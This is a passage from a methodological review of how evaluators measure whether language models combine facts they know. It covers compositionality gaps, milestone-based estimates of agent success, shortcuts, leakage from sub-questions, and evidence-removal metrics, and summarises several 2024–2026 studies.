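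Wrong answers can show where a model stopped. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models 20 two-hop questions. They answered 19 or 20 of the sub-questions for each hop correctly, but only 11 to 14 of the whole questions, depending on the model and the wording. When they were wrong, they typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that gives this answer has probably completed the first hop and left out the second. An evaluator can check for this mistake by comparing each wrong answer with the correct sub-answers, without asking the model any more questions.

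### How unreliable recall inflates the gap

A model that combines facts perfectly can still show a large gap if its recall is unreliable. Suppose it recalls each fact 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. Even after answering both sub-questions correctly, it would have only a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of recalling both facts again when asked the whole question. The evaluator would record a 36% gap caused entirely by unreliable recall.

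In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem with two tests. They count a question only if the model gives every underlying fact consistently across several wordings and answers every sub-question correctly when asked it separately. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates and the order of events, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. When they used only the sub-question test, as most earlier researchers had, the failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. Between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed this test depended on facts that the model didn't know reliably.

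Much of the gap remained after this correction, and its size varied widely between models that knew about the same amount. Three models gave stable answers to 88–90% of the probes, but on questions that needed only two facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12% and DeepHermes-3 47%.

These percentages come from only 17, 25 and 19 questions. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the difference between no failures in 17 and nine in 19, but it could easily explain the difference between no failures in 17 and three in 25. Yu and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the contrast, since developers trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding correct results and DeepHermes-3 by having it imitate written reasoning. The two also started from different base models, so this comparison alone can't show that the training method is the cause.

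All the models did worse as the number of facts grew. With six facts, each of them failed at least two-thirds of the questions that passed both tests. The type of question also mattered. Among questions with four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of those where it had to find what came next in time and 92.9% of those where it had to rank events. Reporting a single gap for all questions with four facts would hide this difference.

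When the models were allowed to write out their reasoning, they correctly answered 70–75% of the questions they had failed. In those cases the model could answer the whole question, but not in a single step. This is a good reason to ask every question in the "both parts known, whole wrong" cell again with thinking switched on. Supplying the correct sub-answers is another possible test, but it has its own problems.

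### Why combining facts without written steps is hard

A language model consists of a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom, each layer transforms what it receives from the layer below, and the top layer's output determines the next word. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" immediately, the model has to identify John Lennon in one layer and then look up his wife in a higher one. If it stores the fact about his wife only in the lower layers, the computation has already passed them by the time it identifies Lennon. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, his name becomes part of the text and enters at the bottom, so the lower layers can look up his wife.

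Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested how well models combine facts that they could not have seen together. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such chains, the training text included two-hop questions with answers, which gave the models plenty of examples of the task. For another 243 chains, it contained only the separate facts.

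The models learned the separate facts perfectly, and they usually answered the two-hop questions about the 243 chains when they wrote out their steps. Without written steps, all of them, even GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

The order of the layers can't fully explain this result. If models spread facts evenly across layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Llama 3 8B also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced it to store the first-hop facts in its lower layers and the second-hop facts above them.

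They suggest that the problem is the form in which the model holds the bridge entity. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to start from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. To answer the whole question immediately, it must use the internal form of the output as an input, which it hasn't learned to do from either fact.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for a similar explanation in a small model that they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the second hop had appeared in training as the second hop of other questions. If that fact had appeared only by itself, the model always failed, even though its lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly. Its upper layers had learned to turn a finished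 answer into a word, but not to look up another fact. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the model ran the same layers twice, it succeeded on both kinds of question.

This may also explain a more encouraging result from Balesni and colleagues. They taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favorite programming language, then asked who created her favorite language. The model had learned about Scala in its original training, which probably included many sentences that refer to programming languages indirectly. Across 17 sets of facts like this, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It could recall only about 65% of the facts needed for the second hop, so it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the questions it could have been expected to answer.

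Other researchers have varied the text used in pretraining, a model's initial training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Some of these people appeared only in their own biographies, while others also appeared in text that connected two facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend.

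A model trained on the biographies alone answered 97% of the single-hop questions about the second group but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. None of nine kinds of additional text about the first group raised the second group's two-hop score above about 2%, although the best mixture raised the first group's two-hop score to 76%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only after training on such connected text about them.

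But the 76% may not show much combining. Some of the extra text stated the kind of connection that the questions asked about, so the model could have learned many of the answers directly. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1% even for the first group, which also suggests that the model hadn't acquired a general skill. Karmim and colleagues conclude that it learned associations specific to those people. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the same limit applies to much larger models trained on the ordinary web.

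Models can fail even when they don't have to recall the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) put all the necessary facts in the prompt: three birth years, including Ann's, and three statements that two people, such as Bob and Ann, share a birth year. The model then had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got at most about half of these questions right, and with 500 tokens of unrelated text in between, their accuracy mostly fell back toward a third. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may learn the skill.

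Much larger models fail in a similar way. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V3's hidden states as the model added two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. It found that when the model answered wrongly, the hidden states contained both numbers but not their sum.

### Recent progress without written steps

The strongest models have improved quickly at this. Adding meaningless text after the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, can help them. The text contains no reasoning but gives the model more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. Brauer and colleagues cite tests in which appending the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. In the same tests, it got 60% of two-hop questions right, compared with about 10% for GPT-4,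 a model from 2023. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, so the tester suppressed it indirectly and can't be certain that the model did no hidden reasoning.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some newly written questions with four or five hops without writing out its reasoning. It failed more often when questions had more hops or needed rarer facts. The tests were informal and used few questions, but they are enough to show that the failure rates from 2024 no longer apply to the best models.

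The results on invented facts are consistent with this. Training data drawn from much of the web includes sentences that connect several facts about most well-known people and places, and Karmim and colleagues think a model needs that exposure. A current model is therefore most likely to show a gap on questions about obscure people, or about facts it learned from only one or two documents.

An evaluator who reports a gap should give the date, the model version, whether thinking was on or off, and whether the prompt contained extra text. A gap of 40% without thinking may fall to a few percent with it. Only the smaller figure matters to someone who uses the model with thinking on.

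### Multiplying the scores of the parts

Some evaluators estimate how often a model would complete a whole task by multiplying its success rates on the individual steps. This is attractive when complete successes are too rare to count. If a task has three steps and the model succeeds at 50%, 20% and 10% of them when it starts each from the right place, the estimated success rate for the whole task is 1%. An evaluator would need about 100 attempts at the whole task to see one success, but can estimate each of the three rates from far fewer.

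Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested a version of this called the milestone method. It divides a task for an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) into steps, and starts the agent at each step as if it had already completed the previous ones. The estimated chance of completing a task with n steps is then

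P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

The formula assumes that the agent must complete every step in order. Højmark and colleagues compared its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks, most of them using GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent got every step right in order, the true success rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, as a user would, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten, and the method consistently underestimated it.

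The agents had found other routes to the answer. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, so the bias would probably be larger for tasks such as crosswords, where the order hardly matters. An estimate that is too low is especially dangerous when the task is one that an AI system should not be able to do.

For questions about facts, the product can also be too high. In the invented set of 100 questions, multiplying 92% by 90% gives 82.8%, which is close to the 84% of questions where the model knew both parts. But the model answered only 60% of the whole questions correctly. The formula doesn't account for failing to combine the parts, which lowered the model's score, or for getting the answer without them, which raised it. These two effects can cancel out, so a product that matches the true score doesn't show that the model went through the steps.

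Multiplying average rates also goes wrong when steps succeed or fail for the same reason. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single hidden condition, present with probability r, determines whether the steps of a run all succeed or all fail. A two-step task then succeeds with probability r, not r². If r is 60%, multiplying gives 36%, but the true rate is 60%. Similarly, a model may know both who Harriet Lane was and who her mother was if it was trained on a biography of her, and may know neither if it wasn't.

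Multiplying an agent's success rates on separate steps gives a safe upper limit on its chance of completing a single run only if each rate is an upper limit on its chance at that step, whatever happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that tests from prepared starting points don't check this condition. A sub-question with the correct bridge entity filled in is also a prepared starting point. A model's success on it is weak evidence of what the model does after reaching the bridge entity on its own, perhaps with less certainty or in a different internal form.

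Repeated attempts make the estimate harder still, because it then depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent has failed ten separate tests at each of a task's four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, then under the conditions that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set out, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress, the same test results support that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

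A prediction from the parts can still be useful if the evaluator also measures performance on the whole task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the agent can measure only imprecisely. The evaluators separately test how well the agent estimates heights, use the results to predict how tall a tower it could build if it fully used its abilities, and compare that prediction with the tower it builds. They treat a shortfall as a sign that the agent did not fully use its abilities, for instance because it took too few measurements. A model may fail a factual question for the same reason. If it knows two men's birth dates but names the wrong man as the elder, it may have answered without recalling either date, or it may be unable to compare them in one step.

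## Answering the whole question without knowing the parts

In the invented set of 100 questions, the model got 10 whole questions right even though it didn't know at least one of their parts. Anyone who saw only its score of 60% would credit it with knowing every fact behind those 10 answers. An evaluator who infers from a right answer that a model knows the parts has to assume that it couldn't have reached the answer without knowing all of them. This assumption may fail even when a decomposition keeps the question's meaning, because keeping the meaning only ensures that the sub-answers are enough to settle the question.

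### Ways around the facts

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the facts the question was meant to require. For example, a model might have memorized the whole answer to the future-wife question from FRAMES if the question was in its training text. An evaluator can test for this by asking about the third assassinated president instead of the second. The correct answer is then "Jane Allison", because William McKinley's mother was born Nancy Allison. A model that still gives "Jane Ballou" is probably repeating the published answer.

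A model can also link the first item in a question directly to the answer, without knowing the step between them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, so a model could link them without knowing when she was born.

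The United States is also a good guess, because it has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country. A model that always gives this answer will sometimes be right.

A model can sometimes guess the answer from a question's wording. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes a search-based system that was asked "'Hold On' features a British singer whose debut album won what prize?" and correctly answered the Mercury Prize. The system had found none of the four pieces of evidence that the question was supposed to require, and the prize's name appeared nowhere in the text it retrieved. The paper concludes that the answer came from the model's memory, but the model may have remembered only that British debut albums sometimes win the Mercury Prize, without ever identifying the singer.

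Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in systems that read passages. One system was asked what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. It correctly answered "1999", but when asked for the film, it said *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The band's name appeared close to "1999" in one of the passages, so the system could get the year by matching those words, without identifying the film.

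### When the sub-question is at fault

A model may also fail a sub-question because the evaluator phrased it oddly. Harriet Lane married Henry Elliott Johnston, but if the evaluator asks for the mother of Mrs. Henry Elliott Johnston, a model that knows who Harriet Lane's mother was might not recognize whom the question is about. It may still have used that knowledge to answer the whole question. In that case, the evaluator could correctly infer from the right answer that the model knew the part, and would be wrong to conclude otherwise from one failed sub-question.

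*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* shows that a failed sub-question can be misleading, because a model may still answer the whole question correctly. The researchers removed every two-hop question that the models they tested could answer without both documents, then gave Gemma-3-27B the remaining questions with both documents, which were often in different languages. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the model failed only the first sub-question in 12% of the English questions it answered correctly, and in 33% of the Chinese ones.

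The researchers then deleted words from the documents to see how much each document contributed to the right answer. The first document, which the model had apparently failed to understand, accounted for at least a third of the measured effect. In most of the cases with a failed sub-question, its share was higher than in cases where the model had answered everything correctly. So the model was using the document that contained the bridge entity, even though it couldn't name that entity when asked. Grading may explain some of these failures, because the model often answered Chinese, Arabic and Russian questions in the wrong language, and a correct name in the wrong alphabet would count as an error.

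In Tang and colleagues' study, the three systems failed the second sub-question in 16–30% of the cases where they had answered the whole question correctly. This is also puzzling, because the sub-question named the bridge entity and had the same answer as the whole question, which should have made it easier. The more likely explanation is that the systems were sensitive to wording and had trained mostly on longer questions. A shortcut explains the failures less well, since matching words near the answer should work for both questions.

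Before concluding that a model doesn't know one of the parts, an evaluator should ask about that part in different words. If possible, the evaluator should also use one of the encoding tasks from Calderon and colleagues, which recreate the text where the model probably learned the fact.

### When models do better on the harder question

Researchers have also found models that solve a hard problem but fail an easier one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) measured how often a model that solves the harder problem also solves the easier one. GPT-4 was the most consistent model tested, with a score of 92.2%.

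Ko, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, measured cases where a model answers a complex question but fails its simpler parts, and the reverse. Their dataset, DepthQA, starts from 91 complex questions that people wrote about college mathematics and science textbooks. GPT-4 Turbo broke these into 359 questions about how to apply knowledge, then broke those into 1,121 questions about basic facts and concepts. Each question had up to four sub-questions, and some sub-questions served more than one larger question.

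The sub-questions had to meet three criteria:

- Comprehensive: together they cover all the basic knowledge that the larger question needs.
- Implicit: they don't reveal or strongly hint at its answer.
- Non-binary: they call for more than a yes or no, because models tend to favor "yes".

Two of the researchers and a graduate student checked 25 of the complex questions and everything derived from them. On average across the levels of the dataset, they judged 83.5% of the decompositions fully comprehensive, 89.5% of the sub-questions fully implicit, and 98.7% of all the questions non-binary. Only 79% of the decompositions into basic questions were fully comprehensive, though most of the others were partly so.

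GPT-4 Turbo then graded models' answers from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. Forward discrepancy measures how much worse a model does on a question than on its sub-questions:

forward(q) = max(0, (average score on the sub-questions of q − score on q) / 4)

Backward discrepancy measures how much worse it does on a sub-question than on the larger questions that depend on it:

backward(q) = max(0, (average score on the larger questions that use q − score on q) / 4)

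Dividing by 4, the largest possible difference, puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Ko and colleagues included a case only if the average in the formula was above 4, so that a model had to do well on one level before they counted a failure on the other. The table gives the average discrepancy for four models from Meta and, in brackets, the share of cases with any discrepancy.

| Model | Forward discrepancy | Backward discrepancy |
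|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.176 (65%) | 0.134 (37%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.134 (54%) | 0.079 (23%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.093 (41%) | 0.075 (23%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.053 (24%) | 0.044 (16%) |

Both kinds of discrepancy were smaller in the larger model of each generation. Backward discrepancies were rarer but larger. When one occurred in Llama 3 8B, the sub-question scored about 1.3 points lower on average, compared with 0.9 points for a forward discrepancy. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

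It is also unclear how many backward discrepancies involved a missing part. In one example, Llama 3 70B was asked whether equations of higher degree have formulas like the quadratic formula. It correctly described the formulas for cubic and quartic equations, said that no general formula exists for degree five or higher, and scored 5. For the sub-question about the steps to solve a quartic equation, it gave a wrong formula and scored 1. If the sub-question was part of only that larger question, the backward discrepancy is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, the maximum.

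But someone can know that a quartic formula exists without being able to write it out, and this is probably true of most mathematicians. The sub-question asks for more than the complex question requires. None of DepthQA's three criteria rules this out, because a set of sub-questions can cover everything a question needs and still include things it doesn't. An evaluator who wants to infer from a correct answer to the complex question that a model knows the parts needs a fourth criterion, that each sub-question is necessary.

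In another example, Llama 2 7B was asked to explain whether fast operations on single items of data mean that all operations on a larger structure are fast. It answered no, because speed depends on many factors, including the hardware, and scored 5. When asked how to insert an item into a linked list, which is one such structure, it scored 2 because it invented the names of three methods and got their speeds wrong. The sub-question is fair here, but the answer to the complex question was vague enough to be right without much knowledge. Graders therefore need to check the reasons in a long answer as well as its conclusion.

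Ko and colleagues suggest that memorization may cause backward discrepancies in larger models. They estimated memorization from how predictable the words of each answer were to the model, but their evidence is hard to assess because the paper gives contradictory accounts of which end of the scale indicates memorization.

### Writing questions without shortcuts

Researchers can try to remove shortcuts from the questions beforehand instead of looking for them afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* does this with a test set called SOCRATES, which excludes every question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text, such as Scarlett Johansson and the United States. The researchers also chose the types of fact carefully and removed questions that a model might answer by guessing or by matching part of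 a name.

A right answer to one of the remaining questions is good evidence that the model combined the facts. But we can't conclude that a model used a shortcut whenever it gets an excluded question right. A model that gives the right country for Johansson may well have gone through the year 1984, because two names appearing together only means that a shortcut was available. The filter also removes many of the best-known connections, and nearly all the questions that remain go through a year. We therefore can't use the low success rates on SOCRATES to estimate how often models use shortcuts on ordinary questions.

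In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) combined unrelated facts into single questions. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the prize in 1937. Probably few texts mention both him and rubidium, so a model is unlikely to have learned the connection directly.

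Greenblatt also chose types of question with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same was true of the intermediate answers. He avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president", which a model may link to Andrew Johnson without a separate step. Shortcuts therefore probably explain little of Gemini 3 Pro's 60% score on these two-hop questions without written reasoning.

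The more often shortcuts succeed, the less a right answer shows that a model knows the parts of a question. Suppose a model knows all the parts of 100 questions and answers 90 of them correctly. It lacks at least one part of another 100 questions. If shortcuts let it answer 5 of those correctly, then it knows all the parts of 90 of the 95 questions it gets right, or 95%. If shortcuts let it answer 50 correctly, the share falls to 64% (90 of 140).

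### Removing the evidence for one hop

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measured how often models need the evidence for each hop. They gave three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, questions with the documents needed to answer them. For each question that a model answered correctly, they removed the evidence for one hop at a time and asked again. The Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR, is the average share of hops whose removal made the answer wrong:

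BNR = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1/Hᵢ) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ)

N is the number of questions the model answered correctly with all the documents, and Hᵢ is the number of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 if it doesn't. The formula averages within each question first, so that questions with more hops don't count for more. For example, if the model gets a two-hop question wrong after one of its two removals and a four-hop question wrong after each of its four removals, the BNR is (1/2 + 1)/2, or 75%.

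The table shows averages for the three models, in percent. For the fourth column, Tao and colleagues instead removed about as much unrelated text, to check that missing text alone wasn't the problem.

| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy with all documents | Accuracy without unrelated text | Accuracy without one hop's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
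| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On the first three, which are standard benchmarks, the answer was still right after about three-quarters or more of the removals. The other two include false trails meant to prevent shortcuts, but the answer was still right more than half the time. On 81 questions from FRAMES, the BNR was only 7–8%. That figure is less certain because FRAMES doesn't divide its questions into hops, so a model had to infer them. Some evidence for a removed hop may also have remained elsewhere in the articles.

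Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that answering them would require every hop. They replaced the names with invented ones, split some facts into two statements that a model had to combine, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In their illustration, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum. In the added text, Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A model can no longer answer by picking the only museum mentioned, so it has to find out which manuscript the son wrote.

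The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the questions correctly when given all the documents. About two-thirds of their wrong answers came from the end of a false trail. Reviewers accepted 98 of 100 rebuilt questions. Rebuilding the FRAMES questions raised their BNR to 89–90%.

In a smaller test with 73 questions, new names and rewritten evidence raised the BNR from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding false trails raised it to 91.3%. Without the false trails, the models still answered correctly after about 42% of the removals. They could not have remembered those answers, because the names were invented, so they must have found or guessed them from the remaining text.

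### What carries over to closed-book questions

All of these models were given documents, which affects how to interpret an answer that stays the same after a passage is removed. If an evaluator removes the passage about James Garfield's mother and the model still answers "Ballou", it may have recalled her maiden name from its training. An evaluator testing reading would count that as getting around the evidence, but one testing knowledge would be hoping to find it. A BNR of 17% therefore doesn't mean that models reach 83% of their closed-book answers without knowing the parts, and a low BNR may partly reflect how much they know. Tao and colleagues also note that BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally.

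Their broader point, that labeling a question as four-hop doesn't show that a model must make four hops to answer it, does apply to closed-book questions. An evaluator can't remove a fact from a closed model's parameters, but can, for example, remove the starting name from the question and ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "a certain actress" was born. If the model's answer is still the United States, its original answer may not have depended on Scarlett Johansson.

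An evaluator can also change one condition so that the answer should change too. Replacing the second assassinated president with the third tests the half of the future-wife question about Garfield. To test the other half, the evaluator can replace Harriet Lane with Mary Todd Lincoln, the next first lady on the same list. The answer should then change from "Jane Ballou" to "Eliza Ballou". The changed question may require a new fact, such as the maiden name of McKinley's mother, so the evaluator should check separately that the model can supply it. Otherwise a wrong answer could just mean that the model lacks the new fact.

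The closed-book equivalent of a false trail is a question where a mistake at any hop leads to a different but believable answer. Invented names work closed-book only if someone first trains the model on facts about the invented people, as Balesni and colleagues did. This method rules out both memorized answers and shortcuts, but models combine newly taught facts less well than facts from their original training.

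### Marking these cases in a map

When a model answers the whole question correctly but fails a probe for one of its parts, the evaluator should ask for the part in other words, then change the question. The results suggest different marks:

| What the evaluator finds | Mark for the whole question | Mark for the part |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the fact when asked in other words | Right | Recalled in some wordings |
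| The model keeps its old answer after a change that should alter it | Right, probably by memory or a shortcut | Not shown to be known |
| The model gives the same answer without the starting name | Right, but guessable | Not shown to be known |
| The answer changes as it should, but every probe for the part fails | Right, route unclear | Unresolved |
| The question can be answered without the part | Right | Mark from the probe alone, and remove the part from this decomposition |

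The model's written reasoning may suggest which row applies, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. If nobody has probed a part, its mark should be "not tested", even if the model got the whole question right.

The evaluator should retest failed probes in the same way whether or not the model got the whole question right. Retesting them only when it got the whole question right can make the model look better at combining facts than it is. In the invented set, the compositionality gap was 34/84, or 40.5%. Suppose that rewording the probes shows that the model also knew both parts of 4 of the 10 questions it had answered correctly despite a failed probe. The gap falls to 34/88, or 38.6%. But if rewording would also show that the model knew both parts of 3 of the 6 questions where it had failed both the whole question and a probe, the gap is really 37/91, or 40.7%.

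## When the decomposition itself supplies or unlocks the answer

A model sometimes fails a complex question but answers it correctly when given the sub-questions. When Madhwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 in what year work began on the second-longest road tunnel in the world, it answered 2002. Given the sub-questions as well, it named the Yamate Tunnel and gave the right year, 1992. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model has the separate facts but can't organize them unaided.

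The argument behind this conclusion has four steps:

1. The model failed when it got the question directly.
2. It succeeded when it got the decomposition.
3. The decomposition added no information.
4. So the model had the knowledge all along.

The argument is weak where it claims that the decomposition added no information. Madhwal and colleagues accept this claim, writing that their decompositions "do not introduce new facts or supervision". Their assistive prompt does use placeholders to keep the bridge entities out of the sub-questions. But it also contained a few worked examples for each benchmark, which the direct prompt lacked, so the two prompts differed in more than the decomposition. Even sub-questions that state no facts show the model how to proceed, lead it to write down related facts, and give it more text to compute over and another chance to be right.

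### Sub-questions that reveal a name or a plan

Leakage is easiest to spot when a sub-question names a bridge entity that the model was meant to find, such as Kevin Drew in the question about Greyhound buses. It isn't leakage if the name comes from the model's own answer to the previous sub-question.

A plan is harder to keep out of the sub-questions, because every decomposition contains one. To decide whether Cyril Ramaphosa could become Secretary General of NATO, a model has to infer that eligibility depends on the candidate's country. The sub-question "Must the Secretary General come from a member country?" supplies that step. It contains no fact about Ramaphosa or NATO, but a model that succeeds only after seeing it may have lacked that step.

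Sub-questions can help a model reach an answer without containing any words from it, so searching them for those words won't detect this kind of help. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes sub-questions to guide another model through mathematics problems. It wrote about two per problem, in roughly 60 tokens, and they contained no keywords related to the final answer.

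### Right answers, wrong answers and no answers

An evaluator can supply the plan and the sub-answers separately to measure how much each helps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) does this with CADET, a benchmark for multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. The results therefore concern seeing and reasoning more than recalling facts.

CADET has ten tasks, divided into 46 smaller ones that depend on each other. To add up the dice in a picture, for example, a model has to find the dice, recognize their top faces and count the dots. For each of these prerequisites, the prompt can contain the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. This gives three scores for a task:

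- Natural capability (NC) is the success rate when the prompt supplies nothing.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is the success rate when it supplies correct answers to all the prerequisites.
- Resilience capability (RC) is the success rate when it supplies wrong answers to all of them.

The table shows averages for 12 models. Cognitive tasks include counting, arithmetic and explaining causes.

| Type of task | Nothing supplied (NC) | Correct answers (IC) | Wrong answers (RC) |
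|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.590 | 0.796 | 0.446 |
| Spatial | 0.556 | 0.671 | 0.439 |
| Temporal | 0.460 | 0.614 | 0.414 |
| Cognitive | 0.406 | 0.721 | 0.445 |

Hu and colleagues calculate from rounded scores that supplying correct answers to earlier steps removed 54% of the errors on cognitive tasks. They conclude that these errors came from those steps and not from weak reasoning. But supplying the answers also leaves the model less to do. Once it has the number on each die, it only has to add them up. A high IC therefore shows that the model can do the rest of the task, and in some tasks little is left.

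Wrong answers to the sub-questions helped 10 of the 12 models on cognitive tasks. One possible reason is that the prompt still contained the sub-questions, which provided a plan for answering the main question. Another is that some wrong answers were still informative. For questions about numbers, the researchers chose wrong answers close to the correct one, for instance within two of it when it was five. A model given "four cars" when there are five has a better starting point than one given no number.

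Hu and colleagues then gave two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, the sub-questions without answers. The models' average score across all four types of task rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.71 when they also received correct answers in text. The sub-questions alone therefore produced a little over a quarter of the gain for these two models. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues had found a similarly modest gain when they gave a small language model sub-questions without the facts that answered them. Neither result covers closed-book recall in a current model, where sub-questions alone could help more or less.

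CADET also measures how much each prerequisite matters. The S-Score is the share of failures that disappear when the prompt supplies the correct answer to one prerequisite and nothing else:

S = (success with this answer − success with nothing) / (1 − success with nothing)

In one task, a model has to put images from several cameras in order of time. Supplying a single prerequisite raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so its S-Score is 0.38/0.73, or 52%. The N-Score starts from the opposite end. It is the share of successes that disappear when the prompt supplies every correct answer except one:

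N = (success with all answers − success without this one) / success with all answers

On average, supplying the single most helpful prerequisite answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of the prerequisite answers. It was rarely the answer to the prerequisite on which the model did worst by itself. In tasks with many prerequisites, the most helpful answer produced 76% of the full gain, while the answer to the weakest prerequisite produced only 36%. An evaluator who finds that a model fails one sub-question therefore can't assume that this caused it to fail the whole question.

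In the maze task, supplying the answer to any step gives away the answer to all of them, because every step has the same question, which is where the path exits. Hu and colleagues noticed this and marked the path so far on the image instead of supplying earlier answers. Chains of factual sub-questions have the same weakness, because the last sub-answer is often the final answer.

### Background text that does part of the work

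Some benchmarks supply explanations along with the sub-questions. SciCode tests models on writing programs for research problems in fields such as physics and chemistry. It splits each problem into ordered steps, with optional background text written by experts. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, then tested five models with and without this text. GPT-5.5 solved 95.1% of the steps with it and 82.6% without it. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview fell further, from 90.2% to 68.1%.

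They then looked at 31 steps that at least two of three strong models failed without the background and passed with it. For some steps, the background supplied a fact, such as that light scattered straight back transfers a momentum of 2k, not k. For others, it set out a long derivation. Without the background, three models produced three sets of equations that contradicted each other for a problem about nanoparticles held by light. Passing a step with the background is weak evidence that a model already knew what the background contained.

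One problem is more awkward for the argument. It used an unusual form of some equations, which all three models replaced with the textbook form. When the background repeated the unusual form where the models needed it, they used it. The repetition added no information, since the equations were already in the prompt, but it turned failure into success. A sub-question can work in the same way. A model that overlooks the word "second" in the future-wife question may notice it when a sub-question asks only for the second president to be assassinated. That model had the knowledge, and it originally failed because it misread the question, not because it couldn't recall a fact.

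Adding information to a question is sometimes necessary. The check of SciCode found 263 defects, and many problems omitted a convention that the reference answer depended on, so nobody could have solved them as intended. With the defects corrected and the background supplied, the scores of 12 models on individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. An evaluator who finds such a gap while writing sub-questions should add the missing condition to the direct question as well. Otherwise the decomposed version has an advantage that doesn't come from breaking the question up.

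### Earlier answers and extra text

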